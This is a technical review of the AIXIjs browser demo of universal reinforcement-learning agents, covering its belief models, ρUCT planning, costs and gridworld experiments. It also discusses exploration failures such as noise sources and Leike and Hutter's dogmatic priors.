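An unseen tile starts with all four counts at zero, which the program treats as a 25 percent chance for each type. Because there are no earlier counts to outweigh, a single wall bit makes the agent certain that a neighbouring tile is a wall. Without this certainty, the agent would soon also lose track of its own position. Working out a map and a position at the same time is a hard problem in robotics, and Aslanides judged it far too hard for a browser demo.

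If the wall bit shows that the neighbouring tile is open, the program sets the counts for "empty" and "dispenser" to 1 each. In this model a "dispenser" always pays, and a real dispenser with θ = 0.75 is a mixture of three parts dispenser to one part empty tile. The agent therefore learns θ too. After n steps on a tile without a payout, the estimated probability that it is empty is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

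This is 1/2 before the first visit, 2/3 after one blank step and 11/12 after ten. It reaches 99 percent only after 98 blank steps. With the location model, an agent that began with even odds between an empty tile and a dispenser would be more than 99 percent sure the tile was empty after four blank steps. The Dirichlet model is slower because it doesn't assume that θ is 0.75, and a dispenser that rarely gives reward could stay blank for a long time. For the same reason, the agent learns nothing about the other tiles when it finds one dispenser, so it always has something left to explore.

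The agent has little uncertainty about traps in either model. In the location model, the map it receives at the start shows them. In the Dirichlet model, an open tile starts with a count of zero for "trap", so the agent considers every open tile next to it safe until it falls into a trap there. The danger of irreversible mistakes, which is central to the theory, therefore hardly affects decisions in the standard set-up.

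Updating a few counts takes the same time however large the maze is, so Aslanides and colleagues could use this model in a 20-by-20 grid, which they considered too large for the location model. In small mazes it runs more slowly than the location model, because generating each simulated percept takes more work. The count-based model doesn't work with the program's version of Thompson sampling, because it stores no weights for whole environments.

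### Planning by sampling the future

Once the agent has a model, it has to choose an action. With five actions and two outcomes for each, payout or no payout, a complete search tree six steps deep has up to a million branches. AIXIjs samples this tree with ρUCT, the method Veness and colleagues introduced for their approximation of AIXI.

A node of the tree is a possible history h. For each node, the planner stores the number of times T(h) it has been there and the average reward V̂(h) that followed. One sample works like this:

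1. Save the current state of the model, including the agent's beliefs.
2. Choose an action. If the planner has not yet tried some of the actions at this node, it picks one of those at random. Otherwise it uses the selection formula below.
3. Draw an environment according to the current weights, and let it generate a percept.
4. Update the simulated agent's beliefs with this percept, as if it had really happened.
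5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 down the tree. On reaching a new node, take random actions until the simulated future is m steps long.
6. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the averages along the path.
7. Restore the saved model, so that nothing imagined remains in the agent's real beliefs.

After κ samples, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

AIξ's exploration depends on step 4. Suppose that in one sample the agent walks onto a new tile and gets a payout. Its simulated beliefs now place the dispenser there with certainty, so later draws in the same sample keep paying out, and the planner can discover that staying is worthwhile. Over many samples, the average return from walking to that tile includes both the chance of finding the dispenser and the benefit of knowing where it is. If the beliefs didn't change during planning, a payout wouldn't make later payouts on that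 tile any more likely in the simulation. Aslanides thinks descriptions of these agents don't emphasise this point enough.

In step 2, the planner chooses the action a that maximises

V̂(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C √( log T(h) / T(ha) )

Here ha is the history h followed by action a, α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards, and C is a constant the user sets. The first term, which is scaled by the range of possible total rewards, favours actions that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried.

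With rewards from −10 to 100 and m = 6, the scaling factor is 660. Suppose the planner has visited a node 100 times. It has tried going left 50 times, for an average total reward of 200, and going up 5 times, for an average of 50. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, left scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and up scores 0.08 + 0.96 = 1.04. The planner tries up next, in case the first five attempts were unlucky. Increasing C makes the search tree shorter and bushier, so the planner looks less far ahead.

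This bonus directly affects only the simulated walks. It can indirectly affect how much the agent explores the real maze, because a planner that spreads its samples badly may misjudge which real action is best.

ρUCT works with any environment that can generate percepts, but this generality makes it wasteful. Going left and then right usually brings the agent back to the same tile, but the planner treats this as a new history and evaluates it from scratch. It can at least reuse some work between real steps. If the last percept taught the agent nothing, the program keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant. If the agent's beliefs changed, it discards the whole tree, because the old samples came from outdated beliefs.

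### Cost and standard settings

Aslanides gives the worst-case cost of choosing one action as proportional to

m × κ × |M| × |A|

where |M| is the number of hypotheses and |A| the number of actions. The standard settings are a planning horizon of m = 6, κ = 600 samples and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. With 100 hypotheses and five actions, the formula gives 1.8 million basic operations per action, or 360 million for a run of 200 steps.

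This is a generous upper bound, because the planner compares the actions and then updates the weights at each simulated step, so the two operation counts should be added rather than multiplied. That would give about 380,000 operations per action. The bound is also generous for the Kullback-Leibler agent, for which Aslanides gives an operation count that grows with the square of |M|. Computing the entropy takes one more pass through the weights, which should roughly double the work rather than multiply it by 100.

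A run of 200 steps took about ten seconds in Chrome on a 3 GHz desktop, and about half that with the graphics turned off. Planning took well over 99 percent of the time. The Thompson sampling and MDL agents need much less computation, because they plan in a single environment and don't update a mixture at every simulated step. With the same time per action, they can use more samples or a longer horizon.

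Veness and colleagues' program stopped planning when it reached a time limit. AIXIjs uses a fixed number of samples instead, so that a faster computer doesn't produce a better agent.

### Where the program departs from the theory

The short planning horizon is probably the largest departure from the theoretical agents. The planner looks only six steps ahead, which covers about 6 percent of the total discount weight, while the effective horizon at γ = 0.99 is 299 steps. Thompson sampling and BayesExp also use this six-step horizon, m, in place of the effective horizon when deciding how long to follow a sampled environment or an exploration plan. Their optimality proofs rely on the full effective horizon, so the theorems don't cover the versions that run in the browser.

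The prior is also different, since AIξ in AIXIjs normally starts with equal weights on its hypotheses. The MDL agent does need to rank hypotheses by simplicity, but the program can't compute Kolmogorov complexity, as Aslanides acknowledges on the website. A rough substitute such as code length wouldn't help, because the hypotheses in the location model have the same code and differ only in where the dispenser is.

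He therefore ranked them by tile order, row by row from the top left. Aslanides describes this as using closeness to the start as a stand-in for simplicity. Tile order tracks closeness only loosely, since the far end of the first row ranks as simpler than the first tile of the second row, which is right next to the start. If the MDL agent does well in a maze, this may only be because the dispenser comes early in the list, so its success is little evidence about whether simple explanations tend to be true.

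The scaling in the selection formula requires a largest possible utility β, but the Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit because a percept can be arbitrarily improbable. Aslanides had to choose a limit and set it at 1,000, which corresponds to a percept with a probability of about 10^−301. By contrast, the Square agent's utility is bounded, and with a uniform prior over 100 tiles the Kullback-Leibler agent can't gain more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

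If the limit were too low, one very surprising percept could outweigh the exploration bonus and distort the search. With the high limit, the bonus outweighs the information gained. A plan that yields one bit per step for six steps adds only 0.001 to an action's score, while the bonus for an action that the planner has tried 100 times out of 500 is about 0.25 with C = 1. The planner therefore samples promising and unpromising plans almost equally. Aslanides calls the choice of limit ugly and arbitrary, and suspects that it harms the agent's performance. Comparisons between the Shannon agent and the other knowledge-seekers therefore partly reflect differences in planning.

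The Kullback-Leibler agent has two shortcuts of its own. The first saves time by leaving the entropy before the percept out of the agent's utility and using only the negative of the entropy afterwards. Aslanides argues that this doesn't change the agent's choices, because the starting entropy is the same for every plan.

That is correct for plans of one step, but over several steps the planner adds up the utilities, so it counts an early reduction in entropy again at every later step. Suppose one plan gains 1 bit on the first step and nothing afterwards, while another gains 1.5 bits on the sixth and last step. Without discounting, the plans score 1 and 1.5 under the true utility, but 6 and 1.5 under the substitute. An agent that uses the substitute therefore prefers the first plan, and is more impatient to learn than the agent in the theory.

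The second shortcut applies only to the Dirichlet model. The exact entropy over all possible mazes would take too long to compute, because a single percept depends on several neighbouring tiles. Instead, the program takes each tile's estimated probability of being a dispenser, rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result. If the maze contains one dispenser and the agent visits every tile over and over, this entropy goes to zero, as it should. Before that, it can fail to reflect how much the agent has learned. Suppose ten open tiles each have a dispenser probability of 1/2. The rescaled values are all 0.1, and the entropy is 3.3 bits. After ten blank steps on every tile, each probability has fallen to 1/12, but the rescaled values and the entropy are unchanged.

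When the Dirichlet model generates percepts, the program also uses the model's average estimate for each tile instead of sampling from the full range of possible values. Aslanides expects this to make simulated percepts less variable but have little effect on their averages.

### What became of AIXIjs

The software is still available, and Hutter's website hosts a copy of the demos, but development appears to have stopped. The latest news item in the original repository dates from May 2017, and the project never had a formal release. Aslanides's thesis ends with a list of planned additions, including the regularised MDL agent, a version of AIXI that acts on optimistic assumptions, and context tree weighting as a third model. The repository's list of agents does not include the optimistic version.

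The most important extension came from Elliot Catt, who helped design Inq and added it to his own copy of Aslanides's code. He also published the exact commands for the 2019 Inq paper's experiments, so other researchers can repeat them in a browser. The commands run Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling 50 times each, in 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids, with a planning horizon of six and 200 steps per run. Inq therefore plans only six steps ahead, like the other agents, although its proof considers expeditions of every length.

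Later work on universal agents has mostly tried to avoid this kind of planning. In 2023 Catt and co-authors proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behavior and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction, instead of searching through all possible action sequences. They left practical versions to later work, and the follow-up *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) is also purely theoretical.

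Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, went further and built a version that runs. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. For each available action, it predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Like AIXI, it predicts with a Bayesian mixture, but its hypotheses are about its own future rewards rather than the world.

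The agent sees the result of an action only after H steps, so it can't learn from its most recent actions. Kim and Lee solved this with a set of predictors that take turns. Each predictor receives a reward total only once every N steps, where N is at least H, so all the rewards in that total have arrived.

AIQI also takes a random action with a small fixed probability, which brings back the random moves that AIXIjs had removed from its Bayesian agents. Kim and Lee proved that, with these random actions and suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of the rewards its own behaviour will produce.

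However, AIQI loses AIξ's ability to take over from another policy and make good use of its experience. Kim and Lee describe a task in which the best result requires choosing action 1 at every step of an episode. If the earlier policy often started with action 1 but usually chose another action later, most episodes that started with action 1 had poor results. AIQI then predicts a poor result for action 1 at the start and avoids it, although it could do better by choosing action 1 at every step. AIξ would learn the rules of the task from the same experience and could work out the better plan.

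To run AIQI on a computer, Kim and Lee used context tree weighting for the predictions. They compared this version with Veness and colleagues' program and published the code.

Other programmers have continued to work on Veness and colleagues' agent. sgkasselau's *pyaixi* is an older version in plain Python. Noah (2026) announced Infotheory in *Open-source AIT Software*. This library lets users combine the same kind of sampling planner with different prediction methods, and it has a web demo. Two months later, Noah (2026) added AIQI in *Even better Open-source AIT Software* and reported that the library's version of Veness and colleagues' agent was faster and used less memory than both *pyaixi* and the original C++ program in every configuration tested. The documentation of *infotheory 1.1.1* lists only that agent and AIQI. To compare knowledge-seeking agents, Thompson sampling and BayesExp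 in the same maze, a researcher would still have to start from AIXIjs or Catt's copy of it.

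## Exploration compared over repeated gridworld runs

Aslanides ran most of his comparisons in the same 10-by-10 maze, with a single dispenser and the program's standard settings. Each agent got 50 runs, usually of 200 steps. Because the maze never changes, the runs differ only because of randomness in the planner and the dispenser. They show how reliably an agent does well in this maze, but not how it would do in others.

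Aslanides scored the knowledge-seeking agents by the share of reachable tiles each agent had stepped on, and the reward-seeking agents by their average reward per step since the start of the run.

The average reward mostly measures how soon an agent finds the dispenser. If the dispenser is 15 steps from the start, an agent that walks straight to it and stays there averages about 69 over 200 steps. An agent that arrives at step 100 averages about 37, and one that never arrives averages −1 or less. The mean over 50 runs can hide large differences between them. A mean of 27 could come from 50 runs in which the agent always found the dispenser at step 125, or from 25 in which it found the dispenser at step 50 and 25 in which it never did.

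With the location model, AIξ found the dispenser early in some runs, late in others and not at all in the rest. Its mean was far below that of AIμ, which knows from the start where the dispenser is. The dispenser is in a corner of the maze, and AIξ can spend a long time searching elsewhere. It can also step on the dispenser without recognising it, since the dispenser dispenses nothing one step in four.

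AIξ explored more of the maze with the Dirichlet model than with the location model. In the location model, a single payout is enough for the agent to know where the only dispenser is, so it stays there. In the Dirichlet model, a first payout raises the tile's estimated payout rate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a blank step immediately after lowers it back to 1/2. The agent then rates the dispenser no higher than any open tile it hasn't tried. Aslanides saw the effect in the average reward, which has a bump between about steps 20 and 50 because in some runs the agent found the dispenser and then left it to keep exploring. Aslanides and colleagues report that AIξ had largely stopped exploring by about step 150 with either model. The two publications differ on which model earns the agent more reward.

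### The knowledge-seeking agents

The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles that the three knowledge-seeking agents had visited by step 200, as a mean over 50 runs with one standard deviation.

| Agent | Dirichlet model | Location model |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 98.8 ± 0.93 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

All three agents explored more with the Dirichlet model than with the location model, and their results varied much less from run to run. According to Aslanides, this is because agents using the location model have nothing more to learn once they receive their first reward from the dispenser.

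Every action then has the same value for the Kullback-Leibler agent. The program breaks ties at random, so the agent walks randomly for the rest of the run. It may find a few new tiles, but a random walk takes a long time to reach distant parts of a maze.

The Square and Shannon agents instead stop at the dispenser, because it still gives a reward or nothing at random while everything else in the maze is now predictable. The Shannon agent expects 0.81 bits per step there and 0 elsewhere, and the Square agent expects −0.625 there and −1 elsewhere. The dispenser attracted both agents much less before they found it. If 70 tiles are equally likely to hold it, the Shannon agent expects 0.09 bits from stepping on one.

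An agent's exploration score with the location model therefore depends heavily on luck. An agent that finds the dispenser at step 20 ends with a low score, while one that searches the whole maze first gets a high one. This explains the large standard deviations, and it also means the score penalises agents for learning quickly.

The Kullback-Leibler agent's 11-point lead in this model is weak evidence that it explores better. The lead is only a little more than twice its standard error, and Aslanides attributes at least part of it to the random walk. If the program broke ties by standing still, much of the lead might disappear.

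The Dirichlet model gives a fairer test because the agent learns nothing about the other tiles when it finds the dispenser. The Kullback-Leibler agent had visited over 90 percent of the maze after 100 steps. In one run that Aslanides illustrates, it first stepped on the dispenser at step 72, with several tiles still unvisited, and then visited them all. Its lead over the Square agent is 12 points, about the same as before, but the runs vary so little that this is now more than ten standard errors.

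The dispenser keeps distracting the Square and Shannon agents in this model too. The Shannon agent expects 1 bit from stepping on an untried open tile, but it also expects 0.81 bits from every further step on a dispenser whose payout rate it has learned. An agent that values information gain has less and less reason to stay, because each payout or blank step changes its estimate of the rate less than the one before. The Kullback-Leibler agent in AIXIjs only approximates information gain, because it uses a rough substitute for the entropy of its beliefs. The substitute works well in this maze, where the agent scored 98.8 percent, but exact information gain might score differently.

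The 14-point gap between the Square and Shannon agents needs a different explanation, because their utility functions favor nearly the same outcomes and the two got nearly the same scores with the location model. Aslanides suspects that the gap comes from the arbitrary upper limit that the planner needs for the Shannon agent's utility. The high limit he chose makes this agent plan badly, so its score of 72.7 percent probably understates how well the theoretical agent would do.

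Recent theory supports ranking the Kullback-Leibler agent above the Square and Shannon agents. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, studied a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to either inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then the display goes dark. Play keeps the display showing random colours, which carry no information about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues proved that the Square and Shannon utilities always favour play, for any discount factor between 0 and 1, while information gain, the Kullback-Leibler agent's utility, favours inspection.

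Viteri and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if an agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each some weight, its total undiscounted information gain is higher whenever it explores strictly better. The location model meets these conditions, but the AIXIjs agent doesn't quite, because it discounts and plans only six steps ahead.

Counting tiles also fits poorly with their definition of better exploration, which depends on whether someone could use an agent's experience to reconstruct what it would have seen if it had acted differently. In the location model, one reward from the dispenser is enough for this, because it identifies the true maze. By this definition, an agent that finds the dispenser at step 20 has explored completely, even if it has visited only a fifth of the tiles.

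Standing on the dispenser also happens to earn these two entropy-seeking agents the maximum reward. They collected more reward than AIξ did with the location model, and Aslanides could not explain why.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling did much worse than AIξ in this maze. It did not find the dispenser before step 50 in any of its 50 runs. Aslanides gives two reasons.

First, the agent wastes time waiting. It samples one tile as the supposed dispenser, walks there and stays until it is time to sample again. Aslanides says each commitment lasts 10 to 15 steps. If the walk takes five steps, the agent may then stay on an empty tile for another ten, although four steps without a reward would make it almost certain that the tile is empty.

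Testing one tile at a time is slow even if the agent always reaches its target. Suppose the maze has 70 open tiles and the agent makes a new draw every ten steps. By step 50, it has made five draws, and the chance that one of them is the right tile is only about 7 percent. It may also find the dispenser by accident while walking to another tile. AIξ doesn't have to commit to one tile, so it keeps moving through the maze and tests tiles along the way.

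The second reason is the short planning horizon. If the agent draws a tile more than six steps away, no six-step plan reaches the reward. Every plan that avoids bumping into walls then earns the same −1 per step, so the agent moves at random until its next draw. In a 10-by-10 grid without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner, so most of the first guesses are too far away. Walls make the paths longer still. AIξ has this problem less often because its mixture includes all the tiles it hasn't ruled out, and some of them are usually nearby.

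A longer horizon would let the agent see more of its targets but also make it wait longer at each one, because the program uses the same number for both. A shorter horizon would do the reverse. Aslanides knew of no good compromise and remarked that he seemed to have built a maze perfectly suited to frustrating Thompson sampling.

Only the second problem comes from the approximation. The theoretical agent can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but it has to commit to each hypothesis for a full effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, that horizon is 299 steps, so the agent would spend the whole 200-step run on its first hypothesis. Even with a very loose tolerance of 0.5, it would commit to each hypothesis for 69 steps and test only three per run. The program's version is better suited to short runs in this respect than the theorem's version.

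Thompson sampling can simulate many more futures than AIξ in the same amount of time, an advantage it loses when both agents get equal numbers of samples. Aslanides and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which each agent had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps. The gap narrowed, but AIξ still did better. The longer horizon lets Thompson sampling plan far enough ahead to reach more of its targets. Because both settings changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each change narrowed the gap.

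Aslanides also compared Thompson sampling with Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each situation without a model of the world. Thompson sampling clearly performed better. His Q-learning agent took a random action 5 percent of the time and started with a value of 100 for every action, which encourages an agent to try everything at least a few times. It rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

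Aslanides concludes that random exploration without a model doesn't work in this maze, but the comparison doesn't isolate exploration. The Thompson sampling agent starts with a map and the information that there is exactly one dispenser. Q-learning starts with neither, and it treats all places with the same four wall bits as one situation. There are only 16 possible combinations of these bits, so its table of values has at most 80 entries for the whole maze. Even if it finds the dispenser, it can't distinguish that tile from others with the same pattern of walls, a problem that better exploration alone would not solve.

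### The MDL agent

The MDL agent also acts on one hypothesis at a time, but it tries them in a fixed order and drops each one only when its weight reaches zero. The first hypothesis places the dispenser on the starting tile. With θ = 0.75, the agent stayed there for the whole run.

Theory predicts this failure for the strict form of the agent. After t blank steps, the first hypothesis has a weight roughly proportional to 0.25ᵗ. This factor is about one in a million after ten steps and about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹ after 200. The weight is still above zero, although no sensible agent would act on such an unlikely hypothesis.

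Aslanides points out that rounding error would eventually free the agent, because computers round very small numbers to zero. JavaScript can represent positive numbers down to about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. With 70 hypotheses, the first one's weight would fall below this at around step 535. The agent would then move to the next tile on its list and, if that tile was also empty, wait there until that tile's weight was rounded to zero too.

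AIξ can move on from a tile without proof that it is empty. If the starting tile is one of 70 equally likely places for the reward, a single step there without reward reduces its weight from 1/70 to 1/277, making every other tile about four times as likely. The regularised MDL agent would also move on, but Aslanides ran only the strict version.

He then set θ to 1, so that the dispenser always gives a reward, and the MDL agent did significantly better than AIξ. A single visit without a reward now rules out a tile as the dispenser's location. The MDL agent checks the tiles row by row, and in this maze it reaches the dispenser early. AIξ does not favor tiles that come early in that order. After visiting most of the area near the start, it moves on to the larger unexplored area deeper in the maze and often leaves nearby tiles untested.

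The order of the list may also have helped the MDL agent plan. Consecutive tiles on the list are usually next to each other in the maze, so the next target is often within six steps. Thompson sampling draws its targets from all over the maze, and many of them are farther away than that. This could explain why the MDL agent searched systematically while the Thompson sampling agent wandered, even though both target one tile at a time.

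The MDL agent's advantage is also partly due to AIξ doing unusually badly. Aslanides and colleagues found that AIξ received less reward with θ = 1 than with θ = 0.75, even though a dispenser that always gives reward is easier to recognise and yields more. They again attribute this to the short horizon. When a single step without reward rules out a tile, AIξ quickly eliminates all the tiles around it. The remaining candidates may all be more than six steps away, beyond the planner's horizon, so it finds no reward to plan towards. With θ = 0.75, the tiles AIξ has already visited keep some weight, so the planner can still find possible rewards nearby.

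### Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling

When Cohen and colleagues introduced Inq in 2019, they used AIXIjs to compare it with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They tested the agents in 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids with one dispenser, again using 50 runs of 200 steps and the standard settings.

Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well in the smaller grids. In the larger grids, Inq and BayesExp still performed about equally, and both did better than Thompson sampling.

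Cohen and colleagues think Thompson sampling fell behind because of its short planning horizon. When it draws a dispenser location more than six steps away, it acts randomly instead of looking for new tiles. In a 20-by-20 grid without walls, 93 percent of the tiles are that far from the starting position, compared with 72 percent in a 10-by-10 grid. Inq and BayesExp always have an incentive to visit the nearest unexplored tiles because of the expected information gain, and Cohen and colleagues note that good exploration in a gridworld simply means visiting new places.

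That makes the gridworld an easy test for agents that seek information. It doesn't require the long, uninterrupted expeditions that distinguish Inq from simpler agents. Inq can learn whether a tile holds the dispenser by standing on it for a few steps, and if it breaks off a search, it can resume where it stopped.

The program also limits how much Inq explores. With expeditions of at most six steps, its exploration probabilities add up to at most 6/7, so Inq acts as AIξ would on at least one step in seven on average. It does so more often as its expected information gain falls. This makes it hard to tell how much of Inq's performance in these runs comes from its expeditions and how much from AIξ's own tendency to search.

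A comparison with AIξ could have helped answer this, but Cohen and colleagues didn't include one. In Aslanides's maze, AIξ clearly beat Thompson sampling at the same settings. If Inq and BayesExp only match Thompson sampling in a grid of that size, they might also do worse than AIξ there. The two experiments don't establish this, because they may have used different mazes. Inq may also have benefited from some tuning, since Cohen and colleagues set its exploration constant η to 1 after finding that values up to 1 worked well.

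*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports the same experiment. Catt writes in the introduction that an implementation of Inq can outperform the other known asymptotically optimal agents. But in the results, Inq outperformed Thompson sampling only in the larger grids, and it performed about as well as BayesExp in both grid sizes.

### Long-run guarantees and short runs

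AIξ did much better than Thompson sampling over 200 steps, even though Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean and AIξ in general is not. Asymptotic optimality is a long-run guarantee, so an agent that has it can still do worse throughout a finite run.

The guarantee relies, as Catt explains, on Thompson sampling repeatedly drawing the true environment, which helps to explain the poor start. An agent that makes a new draw every ten steps makes only 20 draws in 200 steps. With 70 tiles to choose from, many runs will end before the agent has drawn the right one.

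*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still suggests adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling to AIXI to make up for its lack of asymptotic optimality. The maze results don't contradict this advice, but they show that Thompson sampling can greatly reduce early performance. Cohen and colleagues likewise warn that even their own, stronger guarantee does not ensure good performance.

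The standard maze also can't show the benefit of Thompson sampling's guarantee. In theory, AIξ may settle for something good enough and stop exploring, but this maze has only one dispenser, and until AIξ finds it, AIξ loses at least 1 per step wherever it goes. It therefore has every reason to keep searching, so its weakness can't appear, while Thompson sampling is still slowed by testing one guess at a time.

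A fairer test would include a second, worse dispenser near the start. Aslanides and colleagues show one run of this kind, in a 20-by-20 maze with the Dirichlet model. AIξ explored much of the maze but missed the most profitable dispenser, in the upper centre, and settled for a worse one in the lower part. They didn't compare AIξ with Thompson sampling here, which can't use the Dirichlet model in their program.

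## The noise source and the dogmatic prior: set-ups built to make an agent fail

Thompson sampling struggled in the standard maze, but the maze wasn't designed to defeat any particular agent. For two other demos, Aslanides built gridworlds that each expose a weakness theorists had already described. In one, agents that value surprise start next to an endless supply of it. In the other, AIξ starts with a false belief that it considers too dangerous to test. Because he arranged both failures, the demos don't show how often such failures would happen without a designed set-up. But we can use them to check whether an ideal agent would fail in the same way or whether the six-step planner causes the failure.

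### A source of endless surprise

The first gridworld is the usual one, except that a tile next to the agent's starting position emits random percepts, which carry no reward and are all equally likely. Aslanides made the set of possible percepts so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to see by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents are attracted to improbable percepts.

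A step onto a new tile can reveal whether up to three unknown neighbours are walls and whether the tile pays out, so it has at most 16 possible outcomes. Both agents value such a step most when all 16 outcomes are equally likely. A noise tile with 17 or more equally likely symbols is therefore worth more to them than any single step elsewhere in the maze.

Aslanides plotted how much of the maze each agent had visited over time. The curves for the Square and Shannon agents coincide and show no real exploration, because both agents watch the noise for the whole run. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignores the noise and explores normally, reaching what Aslanides calls a respectable score.

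The contrast was weaker in the standard maze, where the dispenser is the only source of noise and the agents had to find it first. Here a noise source is next to the start, so luck has almost no effect. Planning hardly matters either, which may be why the Square and Shannon agents do equally badly, unlike in the standard maze with the Dirichlet model.

A better planner wouldn't make these agents leave the noise source. The noise never runs out, while the rest of the maze has only a limited amount to discover, so an agent that plans further ahead calculates an even larger advantage in staying. The failure comes from the utility functions, not the approximation.

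Orseau proved that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments, if we measure value by each agent's own utility. Next to a noise source they keep collecting utility, but it no longer measures learning.

The Kullback-Leibler agent avoids this problem, provided its model allows for randomness. If all its hypotheses were deterministic, each random symbol would seem to rule some of them out. The agent would count that as information and keep watching as long as it had hypotheses left to eliminate.

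### How a prior can stop exploration

AIξ seeks reward, so a noise tile that gives no reward doesn't especially attract it. It is more vulnerable to a bad prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how to build a "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy despite giving some weight to every computable environment.

The construction works for any computable policy π. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides, uses a lazy policy that does nothing, forever. With rewards and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the steps are:

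1. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and choose a small number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, every reward from then on is 0. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
3. Combine the two into a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The new mixture still gives some weight to every environment that had weight in ξ, so it is just as universal. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.)

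While the agent follows π, each percept has the same probability under ν as under ξ. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative weights unchanged, so the agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1+ε) however long it runs. For ε = 0.01, this is about 99 percent.

Leaving π is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so the agent values it at no more than ε/(1+ε), which is slightly less than ε. Following π has the same value under ν and ξ. If that value is above ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

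With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects 2 percent of the maximum reward from doing nothing will keep doing nothing, even if another action would earn the maximum.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a later version of the proof, in which every environment has a twin. The twin behaves identically as long as the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell otherwise. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original. Any experience that rules out an environment also rules out its twin, so however much the agent learns, each remaining environment still has a far more probable twin that punishes deviating from π.

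The theorem requires that the policy π be computable, since otherwise ν would not belong to the class of environments, and that the agent expect more than ε from following π. If following π brings almost no reward, the agent's estimate eventually falls below ε, and it then has so little to lose that it may risk deviating. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the theorem, one commenter doubts that anyone could punish the agent consistently enough if ε were very small, because an occasional accidental reward might keep the estimate above ε.

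The agent must also care about the future. Leike and Hutter note that with a horizon of a single step, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences, because later punishment can't deter it. With a longer horizon, it can do worse than chance. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π and averages 1/3 per bit, while random guesses would average 1/2. A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI playing any slot machine that pays anything at all, even if another machine pays far more.

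The construction also works only in a world where hell could be permanent, so it fails under the conditions of Hutter's optimality theorem for AIξ, where the agent can always return to any state.

### The choice of universal machine

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which acts as the programming language for measuring program length. A bad choice produces the dogmatic prior.

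For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine matters little in the long run. A program written for one machine will run on another with a fixed-length translator in front of it, so changing the machine changes every environment's complexity by at most a constant. For deterministic sequences, it also changes the bound on the total number of prediction errors by at most a constant.

With enough data, a predictor will overcome a bad prior, because it sees the next bit whether or not it predicted it correctly. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can keep it from taking actions that would correct its beliefs.

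Accepting only machines that can run ordinary programs with a short translator would not exclude the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run the original machine's programs with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 10 bits for ε = 0.001. A test in the other direction doesn't help much either, because the original machine can simulate the dogmatic one if it has descriptions of itself, π and ε. For the lazy policy, the description of π is very short. Any such test also compares machines with a reference machine, which someone has to choose too.

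In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine without assuming a reference machine. He let universal machines simulate one another, with easier simulations more probable, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

Leike and Hutter also describe a universal prior under which AIXI with a finite lifetime of m steps has no preferences. The universal machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as a mask that scrambles the agent's m actions. Since all masks are equally likely, the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of what it sees, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and for a lifetime of 200 steps it needs 200 extra bits to run ordinary programs.

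These results also affect how researchers measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. For a fixed scoring prior, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scoring prior is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

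### An agent that never leaves its corner

AIXIjs doesn't use program lengths or a universal machine, so Aslanides set the dogmatic prior by hand. The agent starts in the usual top left corner and believes that the tiles next to it are probably traps, although the maze contains none. The browser demo sets this probability at 99 percent. The agent loses 1 point of reward per step by waiting in the corner, but would lose 5 per step forever in a trap.

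In Aslanides's experiment, the agent waits in the corner for the whole run and never receives a positive reward. A trap looks like an empty tile from the outside, so waiting produces the same percepts whether or not there are traps. At the last step, the agent is still 99 percent sure that the traps exist.

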